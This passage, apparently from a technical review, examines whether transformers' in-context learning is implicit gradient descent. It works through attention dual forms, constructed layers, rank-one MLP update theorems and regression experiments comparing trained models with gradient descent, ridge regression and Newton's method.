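This has the same form as the $\Delta W$ of the trained layer. The key $W_Kx'_i$ replaces the training input, and the value $W_Vx'_i$, which is the attention meta-gradient, replaces the error signal.

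### Putting the softmax back

The scaling factor is harmless, because $W_K$ can absorb it. Dropping the softmax matters more. Let $\lambda(q)$ be the share of attention that falls on the demonstrations. With the softmax in place, the head outputs

$$(1-\lambda(q))\,F_X(q)+\lambda(q)\,F_{X'}(q),$$

where $F_X$ is softmax attention over the query's tokens alone and $F_{X'}$ is softmax attention over the demonstrations alone. Demonstrations therefore also shrink the contribution of the query's own tokens, by an amount that depends on $q$. A weight update would leave the starting weights in place and add the same matrix for every $q$.

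One can recover an exact identity by changing the space in which the learning happens. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use the fact that the exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product of longer vectors, $e^{k\cdot q}=\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$. For single numbers, $e^{kq}=1+kq+\tfrac12(kq)^2+\dots$, so $\phi(k)$ is the infinite list $1,\,k,\,k^2/\sqrt2,\dots$. They then define a "dual model" $W\phi(\cdot)$ and prove that a softmax head's output equals this model's prediction after one gradient step, with learning rate $\alpha$, on the loss

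$$L(W)=-\frac{1}{\alpha D}\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)^{\top}\,W\phi(W_Kx'_i).$$

To reproduce the softmax, $D$ has to equal the normalising sum $\sum_j e^{k_j\cdot q}$, which contains the query vector. Ren and Liu describe $D$ as a constant, but it is constant only for a given query, so each query has its own loss and its own training step.

### An identity without a learner

The derivation uses no property of a trained network. For any vectors, $\sum_i v_i(k_i\cdot q)=\big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\big)q$. The dual form therefore holds for a network with random weights, for demonstrations with wrong labels, and for a page of a novel with no demonstrations. In Dai and colleagues' template, the words "Sentence" and "Sentiment" and the full stops each add a term to $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$, just as the labels do.

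The starting weights, $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, are also peculiar because they are another sum of values times keys, taken over the query's own tokens, and are not stored anywhere in the model. By the same argument, one could say that the query fine-tunes the model on itself. After the first layer, $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is no longer the zero-shot matrix, because the query's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations and their representations have changed.

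Gradient descent needs a loss, and Dai and colleagues do not name one. Ren and Liu object that the comparison is "more of a formal resemblance" which leaves both the loss and the training data unspecified. Their own theorem specifies both, but training with them would not look much like learning the task in the prompt. The loss is linear in $W$, so its gradient is the same everywhere, a second step would repeat the first, and there is no minimum to reach. Each training pair consists of a single token's key and value, rather than a demonstration's input and label. Ren and Liu therefore compare the process to self-supervised representation learning, in which a network learns to match two versions of the same data without labels.

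*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates the softmax result but goes too far in presenting it as confirmation that in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent. Any sum of outer products can be produced by a gradient step on some linear loss, so finding such a loss for attention does not distinguish attention from any other operation of this form.

An error signal is zero when the prediction is right. Suppose the worked example starts from the weights $(2,1)$, which already fit both demonstrations. A gradient step then changes nothing, and the answer stays at 4. An attention head whose values are the labels times the step size would still add 5.5, giving an answer of 9.5. Its values would be error signals for a learner that starts from zero weights, but not for this one. To produce errors in general, the network must compare each label with a current prediction.

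### A layer that computes errors

Von Oswald and colleagues write down weights that do this. Each token holds a whole demonstration, $(x_i,y_i)$, with the input in one part of the vector and the label in the other. The matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\alpha}{N}I .$$

The keys and query vectors pick out the inputs. The value matrix produces $W_0x_i-y_i$, the gap between the prediction of a linear model with weights $W_0$ and the label. $P$ is the output matrix of the head, and it supplies the step size. The layer then changes every token according to

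$$(x_j,\;y_j)\;\leftarrow\;\Big(x_j,\;\;y_j+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i(W_0x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)\Big)=(x_j,\;y_j-\Delta W x_j),$$

where $\Delta W$ is exactly the change that one gradient step on the mean squared error would make to $W_0$. The query enters as $(x,-W_0x)$ and leaves as $(x,-(W_0+\Delta W)x)$. A later matrix flips the sign to give the prediction.

In the worked example with $W_0=(1,1)$, both values are $-1$. The layer adds $\tfrac12(-1\cdot1-1\cdot3)=-2$ to the query's label entry, which goes from $-3$ to $-5$, so the answer is 5. An explicit gradient step gives the weights $(2,1.5)$ and the same answer. With $W_0=(2,1)$, both values are zero and the answer correctly remains 4.

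The demonstrations' labels change too, so a stack of layers can take several gradient steps. Starting from $W_0=0$, the first layer changes the labels from 2 and 3 to $-0.5$ and $-1$, which are the original labels minus the new predictions. A second layer with the same matrices then computes the new errors and moves the answer from 5.5 to 3.75, the same answer that two ordinary gradient steps give.

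In this network the attention meta-gradient is an actual gradient, because $W_0x_i-y_i$ is the derivative of half the squared error with respect to the prediction. But it is only a first derivative, so it is not literally a meta-gradient.

The construction rests on several assumptions:

- One token contains both the input and its label. In ordinary text they occupy separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer could copy each label into the token of its input, using the vectors that mark each token's position.
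- The keys and values come from the demonstrations only. If the query also supplies a key and a value, the result is exact only when $W_0$ is zero.
- The starting weights $W_0$ sit inside the value matrix, and the query token already carries $-W_0x$.
- The output matrix contains $1/N$. A trained network has fixed matrices, so twice as many demonstrations would give it twice the step size.
- Attention is linear. A softmax adds an unwanted offset, which a second head could approximately subtract, and a single softmax head did not match gradient descent in their tests.

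The result therefore proves that a transformer can perform gradient descent in its forward pass, given suitable tokens and weights. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such weights, and in the small regression experiments it did.

The value vectors need not contain the errors. *Learning without training* gives different weights for the same gradient step. Its values are the raw tokens $(x_i,y_i)$, its keys are $-\alpha x_i$, and the matrix that follows attention is $[\,w_0,\,-1\,]$, which turns each value into the error $w_0x_i-y_i$. Someone inspecting only the value vectors would find copies of the demonstrations and might conclude that the layer computes no errors. Testing the gradient-descent hypothesis on a trained model therefore requires following the values through the matrices that come after them.

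### An exact update to the MLP

The main theorem of *Learning without training* does away with the assumptions about tokens and attention by moving the weight update into the MLP. Let $a$ be the output of the attention layer at the query token when the query stands alone, and let $a_C$ be its output when the context $C$ comes first. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the MLP. If $a$ is not zero, the context has the same effect as the change

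$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The proof takes one line. Since $a^{\top}a=\lVert a\rVert^2$,

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+W(a_C-a)=Wa_C .$$

The altered MLP without the context receives the same numbers as the original MLP with it, so the outputs must be equal. For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{so}\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

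Both $Wa_C$ and $(W+\Delta W)a$ are then $(3,2)$.

The derivation works with softmax attention as well as linear attention, because the attention layer only has to supply the two vectors $a$ and $a_C$. A recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running state, can also supply them. The update has rank one regardless of the context's length.

Real transformer blocks have skip connections, which add the attention layer's output to the MLP's output. The context also affects the block's output through this path, so the theorem for such blocks includes a second correction that adds $a_C-a$ to the MLP's final bias. Making both corrections in each block in turn extends the result to a whole stack. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs of the original blocks with context matched those of the corrected blocks without it to about one part in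 a million.

Other weight changes also work. For any vector $w$ with $w\cdot a\neq0$, the matrix $W(a_C-a)w^{\top}/(w\cdot a)$ has the same effect on this query. *Learning without training* uses $w=a$ because it gives the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. This choice is a sensible convention, not a property of the network.

The theorem also has a version that looks like gradient descent. As the context is added one token at a time, the implicit weights move through a sequence $W_0,W_1,W_2,\dots$ with steps $G_i=W_{i+1}-W_i$. Each step is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)/h$. *Learning without training* acknowledges that any sequence of matrices can be written this way, and that the result holds for untrained weights and for prompts without a task. Whatever content the result has is in $G_i$, which measures how much one more token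 changes the output of attention.

The paper's evidence of learning comes from an experiment that takes a one-layer transformer trained on regression and fine-tunes its MLP on the examples in the prompt. The implicit updates and the fine-tuning updates point in similar directions and reduce the test error at a similar rate. The theorem alone could not provide this evidence about that trained network.

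In a second experiment in the paper, a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. The theorem's identity still holds exactly, but the implicit updates do not settle down as the context grows. The paper offers this as an explanation of why recurrent networks learn poorly in context. Since poor in-context learners also have implicit weight updates, having them can't be what makes a model learn.

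### Other positions and current block designs

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the theorem to every position in the text, to every block, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation that most language models use. (Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before the next layer.) Let $f$ be the full input to the MLP for the query alone and $g_i$ the full input at position $i$ with the context present. The update is then

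$$\Delta W_i=\frac{W(g_i-f)f^{\top}}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

They checked the formula on five-layer transformers trained on regression with two-dimensional inputs, and predictions matched closely. They did not test language models.

The extension to every position shows how easily the identity can be satisfied. $\Delta W_i$ makes the block produce the output for position $i$ when given only the query, even if position $i$ holds a different token. The update must therefore account for the difference between the two tokens as well as the effect of the context. A weight change that can turn one token's output into another's does not have to represent anything learned from demonstrations.

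Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the updates. Within one prompt, the pattern of similarities between positions looked much the same from block to block. The updates for the last token, where the model gives its answer, had no consistent relationship across blocks. One might expect some relationship if the blocks were taking successive steps towards one solution, but its absence is weak evidence against this because each block has its own weights and works on its own representation.

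Current language models differ from the original transformer in ways that break the earlier proof. Gemma and Llama, for instance, have no bias terms to which $a_C-a$ could be added. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives replacements for this bias update. A Gemma block multiplies the MLP's output, entry by entry, by a trained scaling vector $m$. Let $h$ be that output before the scaling, and let $v$ and $v_C$ be the vectors on the skip path without and with the context. Adding $(v_C-v)/h$ to $m$, again entry by entry, replaces the bias update. The MLP's two input matrices get rank-one updates like the one above.

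Goldwaser and colleagues then prove a general theorem with two conditions. Changing the MLP's first weights must be able to imitate any change in its input, and changing its last weights must be able to add any vector to its output. Most current designs meet both conditions, including Llama, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. The output condition fails for a block that normalises its output and has no trainable scaling vector, because the output then has a fixed length. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

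Their experiments used pretrained models. They prompted the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and put its effect into the weights, computing new weights for every token of the reply. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model produced the same tokens as the prompted one. With 16-bit numbers, their outputs matched on 87.5% of tokens, because dividing by small entries of $h$ magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version of the update restored 100% agreement. The method also worked for prompts with images on a larger Gemma model, and for text on Falcon.

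This confirms that the algebra holds in real language models, but there are three reasons not to take it as evidence of gradient descent. First, the identity held even though the Mars prompt contains no demonstrations, and so no examples for gradient descent to train on. Second, the procedure runs the model with the full prompt, records the output of every block, and then solves for weights that reproduce those outputs, so the update can only be computed after the model has computed its answer. Third, researchers can choose where to put the update. Goldwaser and colleagues spread it over all the layers, but note that in theory the last layer alone could absorb the entire context. They also caution against inferring a learning algorithm from the equivalence.

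### A different update for every query

Ordinary training produces one set of weights that is used for every new input. In the MLP theorem, however, each query has its own $\Delta W$, because both $a$ and $a_C$ depend on the query. In a longer reply, each new token also requires a new $\Delta W$.

If the weights may change with every query, almost any behaviour counts as a weight update. For example, the softmax smoother of the previous section has no weights to learn, but its answer of 2.88 at the query $(1,2)$ is also the answer of a linear model with weights $(0.576,\,1.152)$, and its answer of 2.5 at $(1,0)$ is that of a linear model with weights $(2.5,\,0)$. Both sets of weights are calculated as in the theorem, by multiplying the output by the input and dividing by the input's squared length. Each set gives the exact answer at its own query but can't be used to predict the answer at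 the next one.

Linear attention sits between the two cases. There the MLP update becomes

$$\Delta W=W\Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\frac{q\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The sum in the middle is the $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ of Dai and colleagues. In a single layer, it is the same for every query, and only the last factor changes. The theory therefore gives either one update for all queries, under an approximation of attention that real models do not satisfy, or an exact account of real attention, with a new update for each query. No result so far gives an exact, fixed update for softmax attention in general.

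A fixed update might still be a good approximation. *Learning without training* tests this on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. It computes the exact updates for up to 100 queries with the same context and fits a single matrix to them by least squares. On 100 new queries, the model with this fixed matrix came closer to the original as the number of fitted queries grew, as expected if the context had given the model a single rule. However, linear regression is a favourable case, because a model that has solved the task already behaves like one set of linear weights. A language prompt may call for a different response to each query, and a fixed matrix could fit it much less well.

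This test bears more directly on the question than the theorem does, because it could have failed. The exact identity holds by construction for each query separately. If a single matrix works on queries not used to fit it, the context has a consistent effect. That would not show that gradient descent produced the effect, because a model that recognised a familiar task and retrieved the weights for it would also pass.

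### Scored examples and policy gradients

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (July 2026) applies the same kind of construction to a different kind of prompt, which contains several scored answers to one question and asks for a better one. The proposed learner is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The paper also adds tests on pretrained language models.

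The construction needs a single linear attention layer. Each token holds the embedding $y_i$ of an answer and its score $r_i$. The key and query matrices pick out the score, the value matrix picks out the embedding, and the output is

$$h'=h+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i r_i\,y_i ,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts its answer. High-scoring answers pull the hidden state towards themselves. In a simplified output layer, the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$ with respect to $h$ is $y_i-\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average embedding under the model's current predictions. If the scores sum to zero, $\bar y$ cancels and the update above is exactly a REINFORCE step. The match is exact only with such centred scores and with an output matrix equal to the identity. Even then it is a step on the hidden state and not on the model's weights. As with von Oswald and colleagues'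 matrices, this proves what attention could do.

The experiments test whether pretrained models behave as the theory predicts. The researchers put eight scored answers in each prompt and measured how much the prompt changed each answer's log-probability. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its change in log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74 for five open models. When the researchers shuffled the scores but kept the answers the same, the correlation fell to within 0.03 of zero. The models were therefore responding to the written scores and not merely favouring better answers. Attention to an answer also rose with its score, and erasing the score tokens' representations in the later layers weakened the effect.

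These results establish that the models use the scores, which no algebraic identity could have shown. They are weaker evidence that the models do so by policy gradients, since any mechanism that favours highly scored examples, including imitating the best ones, would produce a positive correlation. The probability changes shrank roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The construction predicts this, but softmax attention would tend to dilute each example's influence in the same way whatever the algorithm.

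The most direct test compares the effect of the prompt with that of a real REINFORCE step on the same eight answers. For each method, the eight changes in log-probability form a vector, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.45 for every model and task. A value of 1 would mean the changes were proportional and 0 that they were unrelated, so the agreement is partial. Some of it could come from a change common to all eight answers, because the comparison does not subtract the average change. The prompts also showed raw scores, whereas the exact correspondence requires centred ones.

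The account adds a tested claim about how models respond to numerical scores, but it does not test the gradient-descent hypothesis for ordinary demonstrations, where the prompt gives labels and the model would have to compute the errors itself.

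## Gradient tests in small transformers trained on regression

Such derivatives are easiest to measure in a small transformer trained to do regression from its prompt. The inputs and labels are real numbers, so a slightly changed prompt is still valid, which isn't true of words. The researchers choose the function behind each prompt, so they know the correct slope, and standard software can differentiate the whole network exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that for linear regression "the statistically natural answers are known", so researchers can ask which known algorithm a trained model resembles.

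Most of these experiments differentiate the answer once, with respect to the query, which gives the slope of the implicit model. Repeating this over many prompts also gives indirect information about the mixed derivatives.

### Reading the weights from the slope

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, starting from random weights. Each training prompt had its own linear function of 20 variables. The researchers drew the function's weight vector $w$ and the inputs $x_i$ from standard Gaussian distributions and computed the labels $w\cdot x_i$ without noise. The model learned to predict each label from the demonstrations before it. Training used 32 million weight vectors over 500,000 steps.

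On new functions, the model's squared error (divided by the number of dimensions) was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 demonstrations. Memorizing training vectors cannot explain these results, because even the best of the 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query and compared its direction with that of $w$. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, many weight vectors fit the labels equally well. The demonstrations determine only the projection of $w$ onto their span, which is the part of $w$ that can be written as a sum of multiples of the inputs. In the earlier worked example, the first demonstration alone, $x_1=(1,0)$ with label 2, fixes only the first weight, and the projection of the true weights $(2,1)$ is $(2,0)$.

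Averaged over 1,280 prompts, the gradient pointed almost exactly along the projection for any number of demonstrations, and along $w$ itself when there were at least 20. The predictions also stayed close to the correct linear function when the team moved the query along random lines, and the error rose little even for queries twice as long as usual.

This result is hard to reconcile with a single plain gradient step. From zero, such a step gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i=X^\top Xw$. For $N$ Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between this vector and $w$ is about

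$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d+1}},$$

which is 0.70 for 20 demonstrations and 0.81 for 40. Many gradient steps are another matter. Gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest weights that fit the demonstrations, and for noiseless labels these are exactly the projection. Least squares gives the same weights if it picks the smallest solution when there are several. The test shows what function the model has learned from the prompt, but it can't tell these two ways of finding it apart.

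### One layer and one gradient step

von Oswald and colleagues made a closer comparison using a much smaller model, a single layer of linear attention. Each prompt had 10 demonstrations with 10-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1, and each token held an input together with its label. The control was the same kind of layer with their hand-built weights, which perform one gradient step from zero. They tuned its step size on 10,000 tasks.

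On 10,000 validation tasks, they compared the two layers' predictions and sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query. For the sensitivities, they measured both the angle between them and the size of their difference. Because both layers are linear in the query, the sensitivity is the entire implicit weight vector. By the end of training, the two layers matched almost perfectly.

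They added several checks because such a match does not establish which algorithm the layer uses, and averages over validation tasks cannot show what happens on unfamiliar ones.

- **Interpolation.** The output of linear attention depends on its weights only through two matrix products, and multiplying one by a number while dividing the other by it changes nothing. After correcting for this factor, the trained products looked like the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either.
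- **Shifted inputs.** The team widened the range of the inputs, enlarged the true weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The trained layer and the control deteriorated together on larger inputs, for which the tuned step size is too big. An exact solver would not have failed in this way.
- **Repeated application.** Training had used the layer only once per prompt. When applied again and again, both layers soon diverged. When the team multiplied every update by 0.75, both errors fell together over 50 applications.

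The interpolation test is the most informative of these for a second-order probe. Two layers with the same weights have the same derivatives of every order, so the mixed derivative with respect to a label must be $\frac{\alpha}{N}x_i$, as for one gradient step, and there is no need to measure it separately.

The layers aligned with gradient descent only when they were trained on enough different tasks. Layers trained repeatedly on a very small fixed set of tasks did not align, while those trained on more than 2,048 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

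Von Oswald and colleagues also used derivatives to test the assumption that each token already contains an input and its label. They put inputs and labels in separate tokens, trained a two-layer model, and measured how strongly each output of the first layer depended on each token. Shortly before the model's loss fell to that of one gradient step, the outputs became sensitive to the next token, which contained the label, but not to the others. This suggests that the first layer copies labels next to their inputs and the second layer takes the gradient step. The copying layer needed softmax attention, and training failed when both layers used linear attention.

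### Why one linear layer takes one step

Two theorems explain the one-layer result. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a linear attention layer minimises its training loss by performing one preconditioned gradient step. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently proved much the same result. They also report that Zhang and colleagues proved that an idealised form of gradient training finds this solution.

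The theorem of Ahn and colleagues gives the preconditioner exactly. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along perpendicular directions, the true weights come from a standard Gaussian, and there is no noise. The best step size along direction $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i+\frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With 10 demonstrations and input variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. The layer takes smaller steps in directions where the inputs vary more, which keeps it from overshooting. If all the variances are 1, the preconditioner reduces to a single step size, $N/(N+d+1)$, and the layer takes a plain gradient descent step.

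This formula removes an ambiguity in second-order tests. An earlier section showed that agreement is too easy to reach when the preconditioner can be chosen freely. Here the training distribution determines the preconditioner before anyone looks at the model. The preconditioner is also the same for every prompt, so changing one demonstration's input should not affect the mixed derivative of another demonstration's label.

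The proof by Mahankali and colleagues also shows why training favours a gradient step. In their setting, the best predictor is ridge regression, and the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge weights. Training therefore moves the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression needs the inverse matrix $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and a single linear attention layer can only multiply and add the numbers in the prompt. Training ends at one gradient step because that is the closest function the layer can compute.

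Mahankali and colleagues then replaced the linear functions with nonlinear ones, such as neural networks with random weights. Under mild assumptions, the best linear attention layer still performs one gradient step of linear regression, even though no linear function fits the data. So a single linear layer may pass a test for gradient descent more because of its own limitations than because of the task it learned.

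### Deeper linear models and GD++

A stack of $K$ linear attention layers can perform $K$ gradient steps, but the stacks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent. Their sensitivities resembled those of plain gradient descent early in training and became less similar later.

A variant called GD++ fitted much better. Along with each gradient step, it transforms every input, including the query, by

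$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j .$$

In this formula, the columns of $X$ are the inputs, so $XX^\top$ is the matrix written as $X^\top X$ elsewhere in this section. The number $\gamma$ is small and the same for all prompts. One attention layer can apply a gradient step to the label part of each token and this transformation to the input part at the same time.

The transformation helps because it makes the regression problem better conditioned. The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest. When this ratio is large, gradient descent is slow, because a step size small enough to be stable in the most sharply curved direction makes little progress in the flattest. GD++ changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks the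 large ones most.

In the worked example, the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ are about 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of 6.9. With $\gamma=0.2$ they become 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.8. The next gradient step can then make similar progress in both directions. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from the weights of their trained two-layer models and found values close to the best ones according to their analysis of the condition number.

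GD++ adds few parameters to fit. For a model that applies the same layer twice, tuning one value of $\gamma$ and the step size was enough for GD++ to match the model's loss and sensitivities, including on shifted inputs. A five-layer model with different weights in each layer needed a separate step size and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in total. The sensitivities again matched almost perfectly, but the match was worse on inputs far outside the training range. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for the five-layer model comes from its behaviour rather than its weights.

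The label signature of GD++ differs only partly from that of a plain gradient step. The GD++ transformation uses only the inputs, so the answer remains linear in the labels and the second derivative with respect to two labels is still zero. But the mixed derivative with respect to a label depends on the other demonstrations' inputs, as it does for several plain steps or for ridge regression.

Theory supports GD++ less firmly than the one-layer result. For deeper linear models, Ahn and colleagues showed that one critical point of the training loss, where its gradient vanishes, performs GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but a critical point need not be the minimum. In their three-layer experiments, training did find weights with the predicted structure, and the loss there was close to zero. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes a stronger result for looped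 linear transformers, which repeat one layer. Their best solution performs several preconditioned steps that adapt to the data, and an idealised training process converges to it quickly.

Von Oswald and colleagues also put back some standard components. A 12-layer model with MLPs and four linear attention heads per layer still behaved much like GD++. Softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely. In a trained layer with two softmax heads, the unwanted parts of the heads nearly cancelled, as the theory had suggested they could, but the layer still fell short of a gradient step. Layer normalisation also lowered accuracy and alignment with gradient descent, although it helped on inputs much larger than those in training. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless suggested that gradient-based learning could explain in-context learning in standard transformers, but later experiments with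 such transformers have made that less likely.

### Larger models and faster algorithms

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues compared standard softmax transformers with several textbook methods. They estimated the model's implicit weights by fitting a linear function to its answers to many queries after the same demonstrations, rather than by differentiating. These weights describe the model over a whole region, whereas a gradient describes it at one point.

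Their main model had 16 layers and was trained on noiseless eight-dimensional problems. Its predictions were close to those of least squares, differing by a squared error below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. One gradient step and nearest-neighbour averaging fitted considerably worse. Prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations were the most informative, because many weight vectors then fit the data and reasonable methods give different predictions. On these prompts, the model's predictions matched those of the smallest weights that fit the data, which is the solution least squares uses by convention.

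When the labels contained noise, the model's predictions shifted to those of ridge regression. For Gaussian weights with variance $\tau^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best penalty is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, and the predictions were closest to ridge regression with that penalty at every noise level tested. The model had evidently adapted to the uncertainty in its training tasks, as Bayesian inference would.

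The closest match also depended on depth. On noiseless data, one-layer models were closest to one gradient step, though the match was not good. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. A gradient step therefore seems to be what a very shallow model can compute, and deeper models come closer to the best available answer.

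Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a trained model by training small networks, called probes, to predict quantities from its hidden activations. The probes could recover the vector $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order is consistent with gradient descent, whose first step from zero uses $X^\top y$, but also with ridge regression, which multiplies the same vector by an inverse matrix. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it.

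Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the gradient-descent explanation more directly in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They used the same design and training set-up as Garg and colleagues, and asked how much progress the model makes in each layer. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the model and trained a separate output layer on each layer's activations. They then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that best matched each layer's prediction errors.

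Their main comparison was Iterative Newton, a method that approximates the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ by repeated multiplication:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y .$$

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match this progress grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps.

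The exponential gap follows from the formula. If Newton starts from $M_0=\eta I$, its weights after $k$ iterations are exactly those of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps from zero, where $\eta$ is the size of each step on the summed loss. In the worked example with $\eta=\tfrac12$, one iteration gives

$$M_1=I-\tfrac14S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.25\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1X^\top y=(1.75,\,1),$$

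which are the weights after two gradient steps. Two iterations correspond to four steps and three to eight. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ instead, and the same doubling then holds for a preconditioned form of gradient descent.

No derivative of the final answer could distinguish Newton's method after $k$ iterations from gradient descent after $2^k$ steps. Fu and colleagues could tell them apart only by comparing progress with depth. A 12-layer transformer that took one plain gradient step per layer would take only 12 steps in total.

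The contrast was sharper with badly conditioned inputs, whose covariance matrix had a condition number of 100. The directions of high and low variance changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for well-conditioned inputs.

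This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that the model runs it. BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature from successive gradients, showed a similar steady match with depth. Fu and colleagues also note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Iterative Newton and converge as fast. GD++ had already shown that a method built from gradient steps can correct for curvature, so the two explanations are less distinct than their names suggest. The measurements by layer also depend on output layers that the researchers trained, which might extract a better answer than the model itself uses at that depth.

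"Second-order" has two meanings here. A second-order optimiser uses the Hessian of the regression loss to find the weights, whereas a second-order probe differentiates the transformer's answer twice with respect to its prompt. Fu and colleagues provide evidence about optimisers but didn't take second derivatives of the transformer. A model that performs one ordinary gradient step uses no Hessian but still has nonzero mixed derivatives, so a nonzero second derivative isn't evidence that a model uses Newton's method.

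### Precision and shifted data

If a transformer ran gradient descent or Newton's method, more layers should mean more iterations and a smaller error, until only rounding errors remained. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested this with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 demonstrations and five variables. At first, added depth reduced the error faster than gradient steps would, as Fu and colleagues had also found. The gains then faded, and the errors with 32 and 64 layers differed little. The best models had a squared error of about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

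The imprecision could just mean that the model runs the right algorithm inexactly. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They trained a 12-layer model and then drew larger true weights, which also made the labels larger. At ten times the original scale, the model's squared error was $10^8$ times higher.

Gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's method and ridge regression all multiply the labels by numbers that depend only on the inputs, so multiplying every label by ten multiplies their prediction error by ten and their squared error by 100. A $10^8$-fold increase means the model's answers are far from linear in the labels outside its training range. The model may still closely match a linear method within that range, where most of the earlier comparisons took place.

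Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to softmax attention. Gradient descent needs accurate multiplication, but they prove that a single softmax head cannot square every number exactly. Linear attention can multiply exactly, and with a special training procedure, they taught three-layer linear attention models to perform one gradient step almost to machine precision. Because they trained these models to reproduce gradient steps, the result shows that the architecture can learn gradient descent when trained to, but not that it finds the algorithm by itself.

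Garg and colleagues reported that their model performed reasonably well on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt, such as prompts with noisy labels or a query from a different region than the demonstrations. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), however, reports that its regression transformers were nearly perfect on familiar data but failed abruptly when the data shifted moderately, while least squares stayed exact or got worse gradually. One proposed reason is that attention concentrates on a small part of the prompt after such a shift, so the model no longer uses most of its demonstrations.

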